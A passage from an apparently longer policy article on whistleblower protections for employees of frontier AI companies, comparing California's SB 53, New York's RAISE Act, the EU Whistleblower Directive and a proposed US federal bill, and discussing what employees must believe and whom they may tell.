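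Employees can also report a company for breaking SB 53, for instance by making false statements about catastrophic risks or ignoring its own published safety framework. California's general whistleblowing law protects any employee who reports a violation, including those who don't work on safety.

The text on FindLaw allows covered employees to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. If Korbak's messages to METR had been a warning about a catastrophic risk, it is unclear whether this section of the law would have protected them.

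Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell directors and officers about reports every quarter, except those a report accuses. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can temporarily block a dismissal, and has to consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

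These rules would help most when the employer's motive is unclear. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But even if her objection was the real reason, SB 53's rules on dangers would be of little use to her, because an erotic chatbot does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

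LawAI also doubts that reports will lead to action. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can sue for more. Staff at the military base stayed silent mainly because they thought nothing could be done, and an AI employee who reads SB 53 closely could conclude the same.

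New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees rely on the state's general whistleblowing law for protection. That law covers contractors and former staff, and it applies to any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. Employees usually have to try telling their employer before they go to a public body. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From then on, large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. An internal report could therefore start the 72-hour period, which would make the report harder to ignore.

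Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, copies California's two grounds for reporting and its anonymous channel with monthly updates.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects more people than California does. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for a report. People who report need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report directly to an authority, and can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

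The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and still receive questions from officials. Someone at a San Francisco company could use it too, but European law would probably give her little protection if her employer fired her.

The directive covers breaches of rules, but this excludes fewer dangers than one might expect. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaching that duty. The directive also covers acts that defeat a rule's purpose without technically violating it.

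The United States has no comparable federal law. Its Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and private-sector protections mostly apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The bill has no threshold of 50 victims, and it would stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

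The bill has support from both parties, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no progress since its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave it the best chance of a vote. If Congress hasn't passed the bill when the session ends in early January, it will lapse and Grassley would have to introduce it again.

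### What must the employee believe?

American protections for employees who report a danger depend on what the employee reasonably believes about it. This standard works well enough for a cracked pipe, but it is much harder to apply when the danger breaks no law, is uncertain and is disputed among colleagues.

Suppose Priya, a safety researcher in California, thinks there is a 2% chance that her company's next model will help someone release a virus that kills 5,000 people. Eight of the ten people on her team put the chance at 0.1%. 5,000 deaths would far exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 victims, so the dispute is about whether the risk is "material". The law doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to meet that standard. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 100 expected deaths on Priya's estimate and five on her colleagues', but the law doesn't direct judges to use this calculation.

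Courts applying the federal law for government employees ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably reach Priya's conclusion, so she doesn't have to be right or have her colleagues' agreement. But the company's lawyers would point out that eight of ten experts saw little danger. If those eight formed their opinions together, or owned shares whose value depended on the launch, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, and a judge who simply counted opinions would build the team's bias into the legal test.

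Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never required a catastrophe before treating a danger as substantial and specific, but other parts of the same case law are less helpful to AI staff. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that moving officers to guard monuments had left other areas less safe. The government fired her, and she got her job back only in 2011. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court wrote that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A danger that could arise only under speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. A court that applied the same test under Grassley's bill could well call a 2% chance of a disaster three years from now speculative, however many people it would kill.

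Priya would do better to report facts than forecasts. An investigator can check a statement like "The filter for biological questions has been off since March", and it gives any later claim about danger a firmer basis. She could also report that the company broke its own safety framework, which doesn't require her to judge the chance of catastrophe. But each company writes its own framework, and if it promises only "appropriate" precautions, its staff will struggle to show that it broke the promise.

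SB 53 also sets two standards of belief. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly and anonymously, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under the retaliation section when the company punishes her. Companies can often guess who wrote a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. Good faith is a sensible standard for internal reports because a mistaken report does little harm, so it should also be the standard for protecting the people who make them.

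### Should employees be free to tell anyone?

Companies have good reasons to limit whom employees can tell. A public warning that explains how a model helped to design a pathogen could help an attacker. Details of a training method could let a less careful rival catch up, which is Anthropic's stated reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. Staff may also write less frankly to one another if any message could end up in a newspaper. OpenAI defended its October firings by writing that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

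The security argument gets stronger as a company grows. Suppose 100 employees know a dangerous technical detail, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public needs to hear it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 63%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described the same problem for people who can each act alone, except that here the most alarmed person decides instead of the most optimistic one.

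These arguments against telling everyone have much less force against telling an authority that can keep a secret. If one of the 100 sends the detail to the attorney general by mistake, an official reads it and files it. The "right to warn" letter accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It asked for the right to go public only while no adequate confidential route existed.

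Confidential false alarms also do less harm than they seem to. Suppose a company receives 50 reports a year, each takes a specialist two weeks to check, and 45 turn out to be false alarms. Checking all 50 would occupy about two specialists full time. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare them, and the work is worthwhile if even one of the other five reports reveals a broken safeguard. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that American companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, but the finding gives managers no reason to fear receiving many. Public false alarms do more harm, because people who have heard several are less likely to believe the next one.

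The wider the audience for a warning, the stronger the grounds an employee should need for legal protection. Good faith should be enough inside the company, and reasonable cause should be enough for a regulator. An employee who goes to the press should also have to show that the other routes failed or that there was no time to try them. The European directive comes close to this. California's law covers the first two audiences but doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent. If neither her managers nor the attorney general acts on her report, an employee there can still speak out, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning, but largely at her own risk.

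It would help if employees could also safely report dangers to independent evaluators. Evaluators understand the technology better than most officials do, they already handle companies' secrets, and a worried researcher may already know whom to call. These reports would also let evaluators ask about things that companies had not thought to show them.
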